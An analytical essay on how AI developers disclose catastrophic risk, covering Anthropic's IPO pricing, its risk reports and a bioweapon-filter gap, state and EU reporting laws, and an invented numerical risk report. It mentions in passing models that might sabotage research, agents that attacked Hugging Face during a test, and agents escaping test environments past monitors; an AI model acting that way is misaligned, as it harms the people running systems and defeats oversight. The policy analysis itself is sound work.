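Anthropic's warnings did not deter buyers. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all potential shares.

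In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on November 5. The risk section caused neither cut. Investors had been able to read it in a leaked draft since about the end of September, and its warnings were already familiar to anyone who had followed the company, so a fall on the day of publication would have been surprising.

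The price could still include a discount for catastrophe that nobody can see. Suppose investors value a share at 25 times next year's payout, as they would if they wanted a return 4 percentage points above its expected growth. If the company also has a yearly chance h of becoming worthless, then

price = next year's payout ÷ (4% + h).

A yearly chance (h) of 0.1% would lower the price by 2.4%, or about $2 on an $83 share. By comparison, the price fell almost $18 from its $115 peak to the close on the first day of trading. A yearly chance of 1% would lower the price by 20%, but analysts' valuations of Anthropic already differed by more than that because of doubts about growth and spending. PitchBook (2026) wrote before the filing about a risk premium in the share price, but tied it to whether the company would have a strategy for using several vendors after 2029.

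The risk of extinction is even harder to infer from a share price. If Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate applied to the next twenty years, the yearly chance would be about 0.5% to 1.4%, and the formula would give a discount of 12% to 26%. But every other share and bond would also become worthless in an extinction, so an investor who believed the estimate would have no reason to prefer a different company. A high price for Anthropic is therefore not evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

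### Risk reports

Developers give more detail about danger in documents written for regulators and researchers. Anthropic's risk reports describe ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, considers whether the model could sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. The reports grade the overall risk in words, such as "very low" or "low".

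In a report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the grade to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at the company argued for and against the change.

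The same report contains a correction about the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms used by contractors whom Anthropic hires through outside vendors to rate and improve its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody would have noticed a suspicious request.

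Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything people had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the screening model caught the transcripts that mattered, and the flagged ones alone are not enough to check that.

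Anthropic's February report rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk at that time was "low", and that finding the gap makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula describes this problem, in which most of the risk comes from the chance that a reassuring argument is flawed.

It is hard to tell how large the correction was when the risk is described only in words. In 1951 CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. For the $1 trillion loss in the example, a reader who takes "low" to mean 1% a year would put the expected annual cost at $10 billion, while one who takes it to mean 0.01% would put it at $100 million.

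Anthropic also let an instance of its Mythos 5 model read internal documents and review the draft. The model took 24 minutes and called the draft largely faithful, but it wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model has a conflict of interest in judging an assessment of its own family of models, but readers at least learned from this review that something was missing. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provided an outside review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Anthropic's models.

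Other developers mostly report whether a model has reached their capability thresholds and what safeguards they have added, without grading the remaining risk. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its own safeguards. This makes companies hard to compare, because one may appear more careless only because it looked harder for failures.

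### Reporting and audit laws

Some of this reporting is now compulsory.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks | Published safety framework | Assessment of each model's systemic risks for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code |
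| Outside scrutiny | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | New office within the state's financial regulator | Outside evaluators in most cases, under the same code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally. A report that covers only released models would miss dangers like the one in July 2026, when agents running inside a test attacked Hugging Face.

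None of these laws requires a developer to state the probability of a catastrophe as a number. The EU's code of practice, which most leading developers signed in 2025, comes closest. It commits them to estimating the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate in words, as a score or as a probability distribution. Developers send their assessments to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

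The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. California's fine could still hurt a company through publicity. It applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

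A company that broke its promise of audits under the voluntary White House agreement would face no legal penalty. Anthropic has asked for binding federal rules, and in a June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) it recommended using California's definition of catastrophic risk. The rules would cover developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense.

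### A report with numbers

A developer could report a probability range for each size of loss, the evidence behind each range, and how much it spends on prevention. The table shows an invented report from one developer.

| Loss in one event | Yearly probability | Expected cost a year | Main evidence | Yearly prevention spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 billion | 3% to 8% | $30 million to $80 million | Incident records and tests | $40 million |
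| About $50 billion | 0.1% to 1% | $50 million to $500 million | Stage-by-stage model | $100 million |
| About $1 trillion | 0.01% to 0.5% | $100 million to $5 billion | Expert judgement | $200 million |

Because this report gives numerical ranges instead of calling the risk "low", an official can calculate whether the spending is worthwhile. At the top of the last range, spending $200 million to prevent a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if it removes at least 4% of the risk ($200 million ÷ $5,000 million). At the bottom, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. For the $1 billion loss, the company's $40 million must remove at least half of the risk to pay for itself, so the official might ask whether some of that money should go towards preventing the larger losses. The company could fairly answer that the same security team protects against all three losses, but it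 should then explain how it divided the cost.

To be usable, the report would also need to say whether its probabilities assume safeguards that the company has only promised. Otherwise a planned measure could count twice, once in a low estimate and once as a benefit of new spending. Extinction needs its own line with a probability and no dollar figure, so that officials can apply their own value. A range would also have handled Anthropic's August change better than a single grade, which had to stay the same or go up. If the company's best guess had stayed at 0.05% but it had become less sure, it could have widened its range from 0.01–0.1% to 0.01–1%.

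### Objections to numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction probabilities applies even more strongly to a company's figures, because a number in an official report looks more authoritative than a forecaster's guess. In the invented report, the top of the last range is 50 times the bottom, and an honest range for a real developer might be wider. A legislator in a hurry would probably quote only one end of the range.

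The better argument for giving numbers is that some of them can be tested. The company could also forecast how often its agents will get outside a test environment in the coming year, and what share of harmful actions planted by testers its monitors will miss. If it forecast one escape and four occurred, readers would have reason within a year to trust its forecasts less. Accurate forecasts of these events would reveal much less about how reliable its numbers are for the $1 trillion line, as the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest.

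Legal exposure is a more practical obstacle to publishing a probability. Under US law, a company is liable for materially false statements in the prospectus for a public offering even if it was careful, and the legal protection for many forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. A company that printed 0.5% while its head of alignment research was saying more than 10% would risk a lawsuit, in which shareholders could argue that it did not believe its figure or had left out the disagreement. A general warning is much harder to prove false.

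Victims could also cite a company's published probability as evidence that it knew its models could cause catastrophic harm, as the advocacy groups suing Anthropic and its rivals allege. In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis of a safety risk before an accident. That gives companies a reason not to do the calculation, even privately.

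Lawmakers could get more honest reports by protecting figures given in good faith. Lawyers in American damages suits cannot use the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and California's law already has a good-faith exception. But full protection would undermine the liability approach. The punitive damages Weil proposes depend on a court knowing how likely a near miss was to become a disaster, and the developer's own estimate might be the best figure available.

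Companies would also have reasons to distort the probabilities they report. If a fee, a capital requirement or a damages award rose with the reported probability, a developer would gain by reporting a low one, though a developer that sells itself as the responsible choice might gain by reporting a high one. The State of AI, a news site, notes that existential risk was for years an easy subject for Anthropic to discuss because it helped set the company apart from its rivals.

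Companies can also change how they define their risk thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, the company reported that its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new definition. There may be good reasons for the change, since almost any capable tool helps somebody. But readers who check only whether the threshold was crossed would miss the change, so a developer that changes a definition should report the result under both versions for at least a year.

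Outside auditors could catch some of this. They can check that the company included every platform its models run on, that its spending categories match its records, and that it reported the views of staff who disagreed with the estimate, though they can't confirm that a 0.01% probability is right. Checking the list of platforms might have caught the missing filters before February's report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Trust had not asked for one when the August report came out.
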